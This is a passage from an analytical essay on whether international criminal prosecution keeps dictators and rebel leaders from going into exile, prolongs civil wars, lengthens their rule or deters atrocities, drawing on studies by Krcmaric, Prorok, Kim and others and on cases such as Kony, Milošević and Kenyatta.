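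Jammeh's case suggests that the threshold is too crude. He had lost an election and refused to go, and West African governments were threatening to remove him by force. According to Good Authority, the African Union, the UN and the West African regional bloc, ECOWAS, jointly promised to respect his security and rights, and added that no country would be punished for taking him in. The promise not to punish a host addressed the weakness that had undone Taylor's arrangement, but Jammeh still went to a dictatorship that has not joined the ICC. Krcmaric's coding would class him with leaders who have no reason to fear prosecution, yet he behaved as if he feared it, and the ICC can bring charges over fewer than 1,000 deaths.

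Assad is harder to reconcile with the idea that exile has closed. In December 2012, with rebels advancing on Damascus, he was reportedly "looking for a way out", but he stayed and fought. He fled to Moscow in December 2024 and reportedly lives there in luxury, according to Good Authority's *Is exile a dead end or a launching pad for opposition?*

Assad was as culpable as any ruler of his time, and a French warrant already named him, yet he found refuge when he needed it. The twelve-year delay could support Krcmaric's view that culpable leaders cling to power. A simpler explanation may be that Assad had good reason to think he would win, since Russia and Iran were fighting on his side for much of that time. In the formula from the previous section, a ruler with a high enough *p* stays however safe exile is.

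### Whether the exiles have cleaner records

If fear of prosecution now keeps the worst rulers at home, those who do go into exile should on average have better human rights records than the exiles of earlier decades. Kubota, Hidaka and Yukawa (2022), in *The Post-Exile Fate of Leaders*, looked for this pattern among 91 leaders who went into exile after political upheavals between 1970 and 2014. They plotted each leader's record in office, scored on a scale of political terror, against the year he left, and saw no sign that exiled leaders' records had improved since the late 1990s.

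This is a problem for Krcmaric, but it is not a failed replication. The plot leaves out rulers who stayed, so it cannot show how likely an abusive ruler was to leave. The terror scale also measures more than mass killing. A government that tortures and imprisons its opponents can score badly without killing 1,000 people, and after 1998 its ruler would still count as one of Krcmaric's nonculpable leaders. Exiles could therefore score as badly as before even if very few of them were still mass killers.

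Kubota and colleagues also tracked what happened to the 91 exiles. Fifty-three eventually went home, after an average of more than six years abroad. Of those who died in exile, only two were assassinated. Exile gave some rulers a chance to wait for better times, which future rulers would lose if exile were closed to them. A warrant that remains in force for life makes returning home riskier, even if the host country honors its promise of protection.

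### Where a wanted ruler can still go

Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch collected the destinations of all dictators who have gone into exile since 1946 and counted 52 host countries. The United States, the United Kingdom, Russia, Argentina and France have each taken in at least five. Rulers tend to go to countries that are nearby or have close ties to their own, and a large majority of those from the developing world look to their former colonial power. They usually avoid democracies, except for major powers that are allies.

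Several of these traditional refuges have become dangerous for a ruler accused of atrocities, because Britain, France and Argentina all belong to the ICC. France took in Duvalier in 1986, but in 2011 it refused asylum even to Ben Ali, who had no mass killings on his record. He went to Saudi Arabia instead and died there in 2019 without serving any of the life sentence that a Tunisian court had given him in his absence.

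Russia, Saudi Arabia and Equatorial Guinea are not members of the ICC, and their governments have little to fear from voters who object to hosting an exiled leader. Exile seems to have shifted toward countries like these more than it has ended. Assad had a powerful patron outside the ICC and most rulers do not, which would explain how he could leave while culpable leaders as a group left less often.

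The effect of a warrant would therefore depend on where a ruler could take refuge. A ruler whose obvious refuge was Paris might lose his only good option, while one who could go to Moscow might lose almost nothing, as long as the Russian government survived and still had a use for him. An average across all culpable leaders hides this difference, and too few leaders have gone into exile since 1998 to measure it.

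### Why rebel leaders go abroad more

Rebel leaders show the opposite pattern. *The Narrowing Path*, a 2024 working paper by Myung Jung Kim, covers 452 leaders of 244 rebel groups, 91 of whom went into exile. Kim found that leaders implicated in serious crimes were more likely to go into exile when their home country was more exposed to international justice.

Kim measured exposure to prosecution in three ways: whether the country's law lets its courts try war crimes committed anywhere, what share of twelve relevant treaties it had ratified, and how many steps the ICC had taken there, from a preliminary examination to warrants and trials. The analysis covers 1989 to 2017. She weighted the observations so that countries with more and less exposure would be comparable on measured traits such as rebel strength, foreign backing for the rebels and type of government.

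The link between the threat of prosecution and exile was strongest for domestic law and ICC involvement, and it did not hold for rebels with clean records. But weighting cannot correct for factors the study did not measure. The ICC tends to step in where a war is especially brutal, and rebel leaders may flee such wars for reasons other than fear of prosecution.

Kim explains that a rebel, unlike a sitting president, already faces punishment at home. A rebel who lays down his arms needs an amnesty to be safe in his own country, and international law has made amnesties for serious crimes harder to grant and easier to overturn. In the later version of her paper, she cites Nepal, where the Supreme Court rejected an amnesty for Maoist rebels in 2015. International justice therefore makes staying worse for a rebel, and going abroad can become the better choice even though it has also become riskier.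 Rebels are also usually much weaker than the state they are fighting, so they have less to gain from fighting on.

Kim's results are hard to compare with Krcmaric's because the two define culpability differently. Kim counts a rebel leader as culpable if his group killed 25 civilians in a year or practised any form of slavery, including the use of child soldiers. About 71% of the leaders in her data meet this definition, and many of them would fall far short of Krcmaric's threshold of 1,000 deaths.

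A president who flees gives up his office, but a rebel leader can keep running his group from abroad, as 75 of Kim's 91 exiles did. Gulbuddin Hekmatyar directed his Afghan movement from outside the country for 22 years. But when Laurent Nkunda fled from Congo to Rwanda, his group changed its leader and became much less active. So more exile among rebels does not necessarily mean that more of them have stopped fighting.

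Kim expects culpable rebels to choose their host countries carefully, and her evidence so far is a descriptive comparison. Since 2003, these rebels have gone to countries less committed to international justice than those that took in other rebels. They have reason to be careful, because over the past two decades more than twenty rebel commanders have faced trial in foreign courts while living in exile or seeking asylum, most of them in Europe.

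## Whether prosecution makes civil wars last longer

Even if culpable rulers have stopped going into exile, their wars have not necessarily become longer. Two studies provide most of the evidence that prosecution prolongs wars. Krcmaric compared civil wars under culpable leaders with those under other leaders, before and after 1998. Alyssa Prorok, also a political scientist, studied wars in which the ICC had become involved. Scholars often cite the two studies together, although they measure different threats and their explanations partly conflict.

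### Wars under culpable leaders before and after 1998

Krcmaric treated each pair of a government and a rebel group as a separate war, because a government may fight several groups at once and finish with them at different times. He measured each war's length in days. Some wars were still going when his data ended, so he knew only that they had lasted at least until then. Leaving them out of an average would make wars look shorter than they are.

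Researchers handle this with a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a war ends at a given moment if it has lasted until then. Whenever a war ends, the model compares it with all other wars that had lasted at least as long. If the wars that end are mostly those under nonculpable leaders, the coefficient for culpable leaders is negative. An unfinished war still counts in every comparison up to the end of the data. A ruler can also change category mid-war, because he becomes culpable only when the mass killing starts.

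Krcmaric controlled for the rebels' strength relative to the government, their foreign support, whether there were other rebel groups, mountainous terrain and national income per person. The last two columns convert his coefficients into relative chances.

| When the war began | Government–rebel pairs | Coefficient for culpable leaders (standard error) | Chance of ending at any moment, relative to other leaders' wars | 95% interval |
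|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1997 | 268 | −0.231 (0.173) | 0.79 | 0.57 to 1.11 |
| 1998–2010 | 94 | −0.654 (0.264) | 0.52 | 0.31 to 0.87 |

After 1998, a war under a culpable leader was about half as likely to end at any moment as a similar war under another leader. If other leaders' wars had a 2% chance of ending each month, they would last 50 months on average, and culpable leaders' wars, with a 1.04% chance, would last about 96 months. This doubling is only a rough guide because the chance of a war ending changes as it goes on.

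As he did for exile, Krcmaric repeated the earlier comparison using only wars that began between 1989 and 1997, to exclude the Cold War years. He again found no significant difference between culpable and other leaders. A second type of hazard model showed the same pattern as the first.

### Whether 1998 made the difference

Krcmaric concludes that culpability had no effect on the length of wars before 1998 and a large effect afterwards. But wars under culpable leaders already seemed somewhat longer before 1998, and the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap a good deal. The coefficients differ by 0.42, with a standard error of about 0.32. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five, so the evidence for a change around 1998 is weaker for war length than for exile.

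If the earlier gap would have persisted in the later wars without the threat of prosecution, then the threat lowered the chance of a war ending by about a third. The 95% interval runs from a fall of two-thirds to a rise of about a fifth.

Other coefficients also changed after 1998. Before then, wars lasted longer when a foreign state supported the rebels, but afterward they did not. Income per person had no clear effect before 1998, but afterward wars lasted longer in richer countries. Both changes are larger, relative to their standard errors, than the change for culpable leaders, and Krcmaric's theory predicts neither. Civil wars after 1998 may have differed from earlier ones in several ways.

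Closing off exile also seems too small a change to halve the chance of a war ending. A civil war can end when one side wins, when the two sides settle with the ruler still in office, or when the ruler leaves. Suppose one in five wars under culpable leaders used to end with the ruler going abroad. If that became impossible and nothing else changed, the chance of a war ending would fall by 20%, whereas Krcmaric's later estimate implies a gap of 48%. To account for the whole gap, the threat of prosecution would also have to make rulers less willing to settle. It's not obvious why it would, since a ruler who stays in office under a settlement also avoids trial.

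The later sample includes only wars that began in or after 1998. Uganda's war with the Lord's Resistance Army and Colombia's with the FARC, a Marxist rebel group, began earlier, so they are counted only up to the end of 1997, before the ICC became involved in either.

### Wars in which the ICC was involved

Prorok's *The (In)compatibility of Peace and Justice?* (2017) deals more directly with what the court itself does. She analysed conflicts between governments and rebel groups in 48 countries during the court's first eleven years. She counted the court as involved if it had taken a step such as opening a preliminary examination (the prosecutor's first look at whether to investigate) or a full investigation, or issuing a warrant.

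She found no evidence that the court's involvement helps wars end. It made wars less likely to end where leaders had little reason to fear punishment at home, and made little difference where they had a lot to fear.

Prorok argues in Just Security's *International Criminal Court Intervention in Civil Wars* (2025) that political leaders suffer little direct harm from a war while it lasts, but that negotiating an end to it can be dangerous for them. Abdul Rahman Ghassemlou, who led a Kurdish party in Iran, was assassinated in 1989 during peace talks with representatives of the Iranian government. In 2001, senior members of a Burundian rebel group removed their leader, Cosan Kabura, for negotiating with the government.

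The ICC adds to these dangers. A wanted leader avoids meeting his opponents or foreign mediators because one of them might have him arrested. His government cannot offer him a reliable amnesty because the ICC's prosecutors do not honor amnesties for the crimes they pursue.

These dangers matter less to a leader who expects his enemies at home to execute or torture him. Defeat already has such a low value in the formula for his choice that the prospect of a trial in The Hague can hardly lower it.

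Leaders can have reason to prolong a war even without an international court. In her 2013 dissertation, Prorok studied a random sample of civil wars between 1980 and 2010, most of which predate the ICC's involvement anywhere. She found that leaders who were responsible for a war were less likely than other leaders to end it or make concessions, and more likely to be punished if it went badly. Prorok calls these leaders "culpable", while Krcmaric uses the word for leaders responsible for mass killing, but the same ruler is often both. Fear of punishment at home could therefore explain some of the extra length that Krcmaric finds in culpable leaders' wars.

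### Why the two explanations conflict

In Krcmaric's theory, exile matters because a fallen ruler fears punishment at home. Prosecution should therefore prolong wars most where domestic punishment is harshest, but Prorok finds the effect where it is mild. If she is right, the ICC prolongs wars mainly by making it less safe for a leader to stay in the country after making peace, and less by closing off exile.

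The studies may be describing different kinds of leaders. A president facing defeat usually needs a place of exile, whereas a rebel commander often hopes for an amnesty that lets him live quietly in his own country. Prorok's data cover both government and rebel leaders, but only two sitting rulers, Bashir and Gaddafi, were under ICC warrants during the years she studied, so her results are a poor guide to how a president reacts to a warrant for his own arrest.

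Another objection applies to both studies. *The Double Bind of International Justice* (Kim 2026) quotes Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons, who find it odd to say that the court is too weak to deter crimes but threatening enough to make criminals fight on. Krcmaric has an answer, at least for rulers, since in his theory they have little to fear from the court until they lose power. A ruler who expects never to lose power can ignore the court when he orders a massacre, and then find years later that it isn't safe to leave office.

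### Joseph Kony and the Juba accord

The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), led by Joseph Kony, had been fighting Uganda's government since the late 1980s. The government referred the war to the ICC in 2003, and in 2005 the court's judges issued warrants for Kony and four of his commanders. In May 2006, President Yoweri Museveni offered the LRA's leaders amnesty in return for peace. According to Prorok's Just Security article, an ICC spokesperson ridiculed the offer and said Uganda was obliged to help arrest the leaders.

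Talks went ahead anyway in Juba, in what is now South Sudan. The LRA's leaders repeatedly demanded that the ICC drop its case before they would settle. They also proposed a traditional justice process that would have kept them out of prison. A final agreement was ready by April 2008, but Kony did not come to sign it. Prorok attributes this to Kony's fear of being arrested and sent to The Hague. The LRA never made peace, and Kim describes it as fading into inactivity.

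The case fits Prorok's theory well. Uganda's president had offered Kony an amnesty, so if Kony believed the offer, the ICC was the main threat he had left. The warrants made attending the signing risky for him and meant the amnesty could not fully protect him.

It is much harder to tell whether Kony would have signed without the warrants. He had fought for almost two decades before any court sought his arrest. Uganda passed a general amnesty law in 2000, before the ICC existed, and he did not take it up. He also had his own reasons to distrust Museveni, and fear of arrest would have been a convenient excuse if he never meant to stop fighting.

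The warrants may even have helped to start the talks. Sudan had long supported the LRA but became less willing to do so as international pressure grew, which left the rebels weaker and more in need of a deal. The ICC was at most one cause of Sudan's shift, because Sudan had already allowed Ugandan troops to pursue the LRA across the border in 2002, before the referral.

The rebels kept asking the ICC to drop the case, which suggests that the warrants were a real obstacle to a peace agreement by 2008. Whether they prevented one depends on how sincere Kony was about making peace, and his record before 2005 gives reason to doubt him.

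### When The Hague was the safer way out

The ICC issued an arrest warrant for Bosco Ntaganda in 2006. By 2013 he was a leader of the M23, a rebel group in eastern Congo, and infighting within the group threatened his life. He walked into the US embassy in Rwanda and asked to be sent to the ICC. The court later sentenced him to 30 years in prison.

Ali Kushayb led one of the Janjaweed, the militias that fought for Sudan's government in Darfur. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for him in 2007, but he was safe while his patron, Omar al-Bashir, ruled the country. He surrendered in 2020, the year after Bashir fell. The court convicted him in October 2025.

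The two men surrendered about seven and thirteen years after their warrants were issued, when their positions at home became dangerous. Prorok cites them as evidence that, in extreme cases, a warrant can give a leader a relatively safe way to leave a war. She suggests that those who remain may then find it easier to reach a settlement.

Neither surrender is good evidence for that second step. The M23 kept fighting for several months after Ntaganda left, until it lost to Congolese and UN forces. Kushayb had already lost his protector when he surrendered. Both men were also commanders rather than rulers, and a president with his own aircraft and an ally in Moscow may have better options than surrendering at the US embassy, as Ntaganda did.

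### Evidence that the court shortens wars

*Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court* (Simmons and Danner, 2010) argues that joining the ICC can help a government make peace. Rebels have little reason to believe a government that promises to stop attacking civilians. If the government joins the court, its own officials risk prosecution when they break that promise, which should make the promise more believable. This should help most in countries whose own courts are too weak to punish officials.

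In a 2007 version of the paper, Danner and Simmons reported "tentative moves toward peace" in states that had joined the court, had experienced civil war and lacked ways of holding officials accountable at home. But their result concerns a government's decision to accept the court's authority, not the effect of a warrant against its leader, who may then regret having joined.

Kim's 2026 paper also links the court to shorter wars in some circumstances. She applied a hazard model to conflicts from 1946 to 2014 involving rebel groups with a presence in a foreign country. If only the rebels' home country belonged to the ICC, a war was about 3.4 times as likely to end at any given moment as when neither country did. If only the foreign country belonged, it was about 2.5 times as likely.

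Kim reports that wars last longer when both countries are members. Judging by her coefficients, the main contrast is with wars in which only one country is a member. A war's chance of ending was about 0.86 times as high when both were members as when neither was, so wars in these two groups may differ little in length.

Kim explains the pattern by the rebels' options. If staying abroad becomes risky but an amnesty is still possible at home, they have a reason to settle. If they are threatened with prosecution both at home and abroad, they have nowhere to go and keep fighting at a low level. In a related article, *Crumbling Safe Havens?* (2026), Kim finds that governments grant amnesties for serious crimes more often to rebels who face a greater risk of prosecution in their foreign refuges.

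Kim's estimates for investigations fit this explanation less well. Wars were more than four times as likely to end where the ICC had an open investigation in the rebels' home country and the host country held no trials of foreigners. By her argument, an investigation at home should make an amnesty less believable and the war longer, as Prorok found. When Kim measured how far the ICC's involvement at home had progressed, she found no clear effect, though that analysis includes only 23 war endings.

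Kim's model implies that wars almost never end when an investigation at home coincides with trials in the host country. She acknowledges that such cases are rare, and an estimate this extreme usually means that none of those wars ended during the study. She also reports that the effect of investigations seems to change over the course of a war, so the fourfold figure is at best an average.

Her model also does not control for the calendar year. No country could join the ICC before 1998 or face an investigation before 2002, and most of the years in her data are earlier. If wars with cross-border rebels ended sooner in the 2000s for some other reason, her estimate of the court's effect would include part of that change.

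Peace agreements suggest how negotiators adapt to the ICC. In *Threats and Commitments*, Bates (2025) counts 832 agreements related to civil conflicts since the court's creation in 2002, almost 30% of them in states where the ICC was involved. She studied the text of agreements up to 2019 and found that negotiators were more likely to promise trials in national courts when the ICC was involved or threatening to be. Because the ICC is a court of last resort, such a promise may spare leaders a trial in The Hague.

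Prorok cites Colombia, one of her main cases, as a place where the ICC made negotiations harder by ruling out amnesty. The ICC prosecutor's preliminary examination of the country had been public since 2006. When the government changed the constitution in 2012 to prepare for peace with the FARC, the prosecutor warned against measures that would shield people from criminal responsibility. The two sides nevertheless signed an agreement in 2016 that included a special system of trials. Bates found that leaders who had hoped to make such promises only for show were later bound by them.

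The number of agreements doesn't show whether the court made peace more or less likely, because a failing peace process can produce several partial agreements, as the one in Juba did. Bates's evidence does show that a settlement can still be possible when the ICC is involved, at least where a government has courts that can plausibly hold trials.

### Which wars the court enters

The ICC tends to enter wars that would have been hard to end even without its involvement. It acts where crimes are grave and national courts are failing, and both are likely in a long, brutal war. Governments sometimes ask for its help because they cannot defeat the rebels. Uganda had been fighting the LRA for more than fifteen years when it asked the ICC to investigate. Wars with ICC involvement could therefore last longer than other wars even if the court had no effect on their length.

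Prorok corrected for this statistically and still found that ICC involvement prolonged wars when leaders had little to fear at home. Such corrections require either measuring what draws the court into a war or making assumptions about it. The ICC had opened investigations in only eight countries by the end of 2013, so there is little data to test those assumptions.

Selection can also make the court look better than it is. Investigators find it easier to work where fighting is dying down and the government cooperates, which might explain part of Kim's fourfold figure. States also choose whether to join the court. In *Ratification Patterns and the International Criminal Court*, Terrence Chapman and Stephen Chaudoin found that democracies with little internal violence were the most likely to join, while nondemocracies with weak legal systems and a history of political violence tended to stay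 out. They present this as a challenge to Simmons and Danner. If governments that fear prosecution avoid joining, the few war-torn states that do join may already have been more inclined to make peace.

This problem affects Krcmaric's comparison less, because Pinochet's arrest changed the prospects of all culpable rulers, including those whose wars the ICC was never involved in. But if the threat of prosecution deterred some leaders from mass killing, those who still killed on that scale might have fought longer wars even if they could have gone into exile. He tested for this kind of difference when he studied exile, but his draft describes no such test for the length of wars.

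## Whether prosecution keeps rulers in office longer

Most authoritarian rulers are not fighting a civil war, so studies of how long wars last leave them out. If fear of prosecution keeps such a ruler in office, the harm is extra years of dictatorship. The evidence for this effect is mostly indirect, because researchers have usually studied whether dictatorships become democracies or whether dictators step down peacefully. The few who measured how long individual leaders stay in office have found more about the effect of ICC membership than about the effect of charges.

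### Trials in neighbouring countries

In *Human Rights Prosecutions and Autocratic Survival*, Escribà-Folch and Wright (2015) studied whether dictatorships are less likely to become democracies when neighbouring countries prosecute officials for past human rights abuses. They expected the answer to depend on what the ruler and his circle could keep after giving up power. A ruling party may win later elections, and an army that hands over the government still has its weapons. A personalist dictator, whose power rests on himself rather than on a party or the army, usually has neither to protect him.

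As expected, personalist dictatorships were less likely to democratize when their neighbours held trials, while the trials did not deter other dictatorships from democratizing.

This finding is about regimes, which can outlast their leaders. Mexico's ruling party changed presidents every six years for decades without losing power. In a personalist dictatorship the ruler and the regime usually fall together, so the finding is closer to one about his time in office, but another dictator may still overthrow him. An early version of the work, *Do Human Rights Prosecutions Deter Dictators From Leaving Power?* (Escribà-Folch and Wright, 2011), found no link between neighbours' trials and the chance that one dictatorship would replace another. Escribà-Folch and Wright thought this made sense because fallen dictators usually face punishment only once their country is a democracy.

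If trials in neighbouring countries make personalist regimes less likely to democratize and do not affect the other ways they fall, those regimes must last longer on average. But even a large effect on democratization may add only a few years to a dictator's rule. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regime has a 3% chance each year of becoming a democracy and a 4% chance of giving way to another dictatorship. It would last about 14 years on average. If trials next door halved the chance of democratization, it would last about 18.

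The trials in this study took place in countries that had moved away from dictatorship. A dictator watching them learns what a democratic successor might do to him at home, but not whether Saudi Arabia would hand him over to a court if he fled there. The study therefore supports the idea that rulers stay because they fear punishment, but it doesn't show that they stay because they have lost the option of exile, and it doesn't test the effect of a warrant.

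### Whether dictators step down peacefully

Nalepa and Powell (2016), in *The Role of Domestic Opposition and International Justice Regimes in Peaceful Transitions*, deal more directly with the ICC. They used data from 1998 to 2007 to study when autocrats give up power peacefully. They argue that a dictator can put more trust in a promise of amnesty from an opposition that has killed civilians, because that opposition has its own reasons to avoid trials for past crimes. A strong international court undermines this bargain because it might prosecute both sides whatever they have agreed.

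Chicago Policy Review's *Intermestic Dynamics of Power Transitions in Dictatorships* describes a study in which researchers judged the court stronger where the dictator's country and its neighbours had joined the ICC. Under a weak court, a culpable dictator's estimated chance of leaving peacefully rose from around 50% when the opposition had killed no civilians to over 90% when it had killed 12,623. Under a strong court, his chance stayed only slightly above zero, however many civilians the opposition had killed.

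These percentages are hard to take literally. If they are yearly chances, they cannot describe a typical culpable dictator, because far fewer than half of such dictators step down peacefully each year. The 50% figure is also high given the theory's prediction that a dictator facing an opposition that is not culpable will usually stay, even where the court is weak.

Nalepa and Powell report that the pattern under a weak court is largely the same however guilty the dictator is. This fits poorly with their explanation, since a dictator with little to answer for does not need an amnesty and should care less whether he can trust one. An opposition that can kill thousands of people may simply be powerful, which would make any dictator more willing to negotiate.

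The ICC had not issued a warrant for any sitting ruler by 2007, so the comparison between a strong and a weak court only compares places where states had joined with places where they had not. Membership was common in Africa and Latin America and rare in the Middle East, and dictatorships in those regions differ in many other ways. A low chance of peaceful exit also does not by itself mean a longer reign, because a dictator may soon lose power in another way, such as a coup.

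### How membership can protect a ruler

Johns and Parente (2022), in *The Politics of Punishment*, measure how long dictators survive in office. They find that dictators who join the ICC are more likely to stay in power, but they attribute this to dictators' ability to use the court against their rivals.

A government can refer its enemies to the prosecutor, while rebels can only send a complaint. The government also controls roads, travel permits, records and the police who protect witnesses, so it can help investigate the rebels and obstruct an investigation of its own army. The Central African Republic asked the court to investigate the government's opponents in 2004 and again in 2014, the second time over crimes committed since August 2012. Its requests left out the atrocities that government forces committed between 2005 and 2008, for which its parliament had passed an amnesty.

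An earlier study, *The Power and Politicized Expansion of the International Criminal Court* (Hashimoto 2012), also found that leaders who accept the court's jurisdiction have longer and more peaceful terms in office. It attributes this to many governments' dependence on foreign money. Wealthy democracies may cut off funds to a country whose leader the court has accused, so a rival who seizes power through atrocities could end up with a bankrupt state. That prospect may deter him and his foreign backers from trying.

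Membership might also discourage a ruler's rivals. James Hollyer, writing on The Monkey Cage (2011), a political science blog, argued that an autocrat who joins a human rights treaty exposes himself to prosecution if he loses power. His opponents can infer that he will fight hard to keep it, and some give up. In Hollyer's account, the worst autocrats stay in office longer as a result.

Only Hollyer's argument relies on the ruler's fear of what would happen after he lost power. If the other two are right, a dictator could last longer under the court without ever considering stepping down. So evidence that rulers of member states stay in office longer is not enough to show that the threat of prosecution makes them cling to power.

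Leaders choose whether to join the court, which also complicates the comparison. Johns and Parente find that dictators are most likely to join when they face strong opponents, which should make members' time in office look shorter. But Hashimoto finds that leaders join when they can limit their own exposure to prosecution, and a ruler with that much control over his police and officials might have lasted longer even without joining.

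### How a charge could bring a ruler down

A charge against the ruler himself may have the opposite effect from membership. He holds power only while enough officers, officials and businessmen think they are better off with him. Once a court has accused him, foreign governments may refuse to meet him, and aid and investment may stop until he leaves. His colleagues can hope to end the country's isolation, and perhaps protect themselves, by helping to remove him. His own wish to stay then matters less, because the people who keep him in power no longer want him there.

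Payam Akhavan, a former legal adviser to the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, defends a version of this view in *Are International Criminal Tribunals a Disincentive to Peace?* (2009), arguing that charges stigmatize leaders and weaken their hold on power. His main example from the Balkans is the Bosnian Serb leaders Radovan Karadžić and Ratko Mladić. Their removal from politics after the tribunal charged them helped stabilize Bosnia following the 1995 peace agreement.

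Akhavan credits peacekeepers and conditions on economic aid with making the tribunal effective there. He concedes that a charge may do little more than restrict travel for a ruler who is firmly in control, and that it can turn a nationalist leader into a martyr. He thinks it is a mistake to look for a mechanical cause and effect, and proposes asking whether a court had an appreciable role alongside other measures. That is a sensible way to write the history of one country, but it is a weak test of the theory, because a supporter can credit the court when a charged leader falls and blame other governments when he survives.

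Hashimoto offers statistical evidence for the isolation argument. Using data on leaders from 1993 to 2008, he found that an indictment by any international criminal court greatly increased a leader's chance of losing office, and had larger consequences than other public reports of prosecutable abuses under that leader's government. When a charged leader refused to step down, the country's economic output and the development aid it received from rich democracies fell sharply.

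Hardly any sitting leaders had faced international charges by the end of 2008. Judges had approved public charges against two heads of state in office, Slobodan Milošević of Yugoslavia and Charles Taylor of Liberia, and the ICC prosecutor had requested a warrant for a third, Omar al-Bashir of Sudan. Milošević and Taylor both lost power within a year and a half of the charges becoming public. Bashir stayed in power for ten years after his warrant was issued, but the data do not cover any of those years.

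### Milošević after his indictment

The Yugoslav tribunal announced its charges against Milošević on 27 May 1999, while NATO was bombing Yugoslavia to make him withdraw his forces from Kosovo. He accepted NATO's terms a week later. If the indictment gave him a reason to keep fighting, it was outweighed by other pressures, including the bombing and Russia's refusal to rescue him.

In July 2000 Slobodan Milošević changed the constitution so he could run for president again, and he called an election for September, well before his term ended. He presumably expected to win. The opposition united behind Vojislav Koštunica, and when the authorities refused to accept that Koštunica had won outright, strikes and protests spread. On 5 October a crowd stormed the parliament in Belgrade and the security forces did not stop it. Milošević conceded the next day.

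The isolation argument can explain part of Milošević's fall. Western governments had made it clear that they would lift sanctions and send aid once he was gone, and the charges made it harder for them to deal with him again. Voters and police commanders had reason to want a president whom other countries would receive. But he had also just lost Kosovo, the economy was in ruins, and large protests had shaken his government in the winter of 1996–97, before the tribunal charged him. He could well have lost the election without the indictment.

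Milošević's attempt to avoid conceding is consistent with fear of prosecution, though many uncharged rulers have also tried to steal elections. Koštunica criticized the tribunal and opposed sending Milošević there, which may have made defeat look less dangerous. Milošević stayed in Belgrade after his fall, and Serbian police arrested him in April 2001. Serbia's government sent him to The Hague that June over Koštunica's objections. A later ruler could reasonably conclude that a successor's opposition to a transfer may not prevent it.

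### Kenyatta and Ruto in 2013

Kenya's 2013 election shows how accused politicians can use a charge to gather support. More than 1,100 people had died in violence after the disputed election of December 2007. The ICC charged Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, who had been on opposite sides, with crimes against humanity. The two then formed an alliance and ran together for president and deputy president. They campaigned against the court as a foreign intrusion into Kenya's affairs, and used Western diplomats' warnings of consequences if they won to support that message.

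Kenyatta won in March 2013 with 50.07% of the vote, only about 8,000 votes more than he needed to avoid a second round, so a modest increase in turnout among his supporters could have made the difference. The ICC charges probably helped him more by uniting him with William Ruto, who was also charged. Their ethnic communities, the Kikuyu and the Kalenjin, had fought each other five years earlier and together made up a large bloc of voters. Both men had strong followings before the ICC became involved, so the election result does not show how many votes the charges won them.

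Kenyatta was a cabinet minister when the court charged him, and his case shows how becoming president could help a defendant. The prosecutor withdrew the charges in December 2014, complaining that Kenya's government had not provided the evidence she needed and that people had pressured witnesses. Judges ended Ruto's case in 2016 for lack of evidence, and one of them cited witness interference and political meddling. Johns and Parente describe these advantages, and a charged leader who expects them has a strong reason to win or keep office. Kenyatta no longer had that reason once his case was over. He left in 2022 at the constitutional limit of two terms, and Ruto succeeded him.

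### Rulers whom a court charged while they were in power

Eight national rulers were in power when judges approved charges against them that have been made public. The charges came from international courts or courts with international judges. The status of rulers still in power is given as of early October 2026.

| Ruler | Court | Charges made public | How and when he left | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
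| Slobodan Milošević, Yugoslavia | UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia | 27 May 1999 | Conceded an election after mass protests, 6 October 2000 | 16 months |
| Charles Taylor, Liberia | Special Court for Sierra Leone | 4 June 2003 | Resigned and went to Nigeria, 11 August 2003 | 2 months |
| Omar al-Bashir, Sudan | ICC | 4 March 2009 | The army removed him during mass protests, 11 April 2019 | 10 years |
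| Muammar Gaddafi, Libya | ICC | 27 June 2011 | Lost Tripoli in August 2011; rebels captured him and he died on 20 October | Under 4 months |
| Hashim Thaçi, Kosovo | Kosovo Specialist Chambers | 5 November 2020 | Resigned to face trial, 5 November 2020 | Same day |
| Vladimir Putin, Russia | ICC | 17 March 2023 | In office | 3½ years so far |
| Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel | ICC | 21 November 2024 | In office | 22 months so far |
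| Haibatullah Akhundzada, Afghanistan | ICC | 8 July 2025 | In power | 15 months so far |

Thaçi is a borderline case. The Kosovo Specialist Chambers belong to Kosovo's legal system, although their judges are foreign and they sit in The Hague. Prosecutors had announced the accusations more than four months before he resigned. Akhundzada, the Taliban's supreme leader, is accused of persecuting women and girls. He holds no elected office and rarely appears in public, so a travel ban affects him little.

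The table leaves out Kenyatta, whom the court charged before he became president, and Côte d'Ivoire's Laurent Gbagbo, whose warrant came after his capture. It also leaves out leaders of territories that were not independent states. Milan Milutinović, the president of Serbia within Yugoslavia, faced the same indictment as Milošević and served three and a half more years, until his term ended. Ramush Haradinaj, prime minister of Kosovo when the UN administered it, resigned in 2005 as soon as he learned of the charges against him.

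The eight rulers have spent a total of about 18½ years in power under public charges, more than half of which were Bashir's. Five of the eight have left office, or one departure every 3.7 years. With so few departures, and assuming a constant risk, the underlying rate could be anywhere from one every year and a half to one about every eleven years, a range that would fit both a shaky coalition government and an entrenched dictatorship.

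More similar cases would narrow that range but would not show what effect the charges had. When the charges became public, NATO was bombing Yugoslavia and Libya, and rebels were closing in on Taylor's capital. Milošević, Gaddafi and Taylor all lost power within 16 months. Bashir, Putin, Netanyahu and Akhundzada had much firmer control of their capitals when judges approved the charges against them, and they stayed in power longer. The simplest reading of the table is that weak rulers fall sooner than strong ones, whether or not they are charged.

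Krcmaric makes a related objection to studies that look only at places where an international court has stepped in, because they have no comparison group. To learn whether the indictment shortened or lengthened Milošević's rule, one would need to compare him with rulers who had also just lost a war, were under sanctions and faced a united opposition in an election, but whom no court had charged. Very few such rulers exist, and each would differ from Milošević in ways that could matter as much as the indictment.

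## Whether the threat of prosecution prevents atrocities

If rulers who order mass killings cannot retire safely abroad, a ruler who may one day need exile has a reason not to order them. Krcmaric argues that this lack of safe exile both deters atrocities and prolongs wars. A government that offered such a ruler safe exile to end one war would also signal to other rulers that they can order mass killings and still retire safely.

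### Before and after the first massacre

Suppose a ruler is about to lose power to an uprising. Under the formula used earlier for a ruler's choice, staying in power is worth 1 to him, and exile that is 95% safe is worth 0.48. He could order his troops to massacre the protesters and flee if that fails. If a massacre wouldn't worsen his prospects abroad, he loses nothing by trying it, because exile would still be worth 0.48.

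Now suppose a massacre would cut the chance that exile is safe to 40%, so that exile would be worth only 0.26 to the leader afterwards. He would then give up a good retirement for a gamble, so the massacre is worth it to him only if its chance of success is above about 30%.

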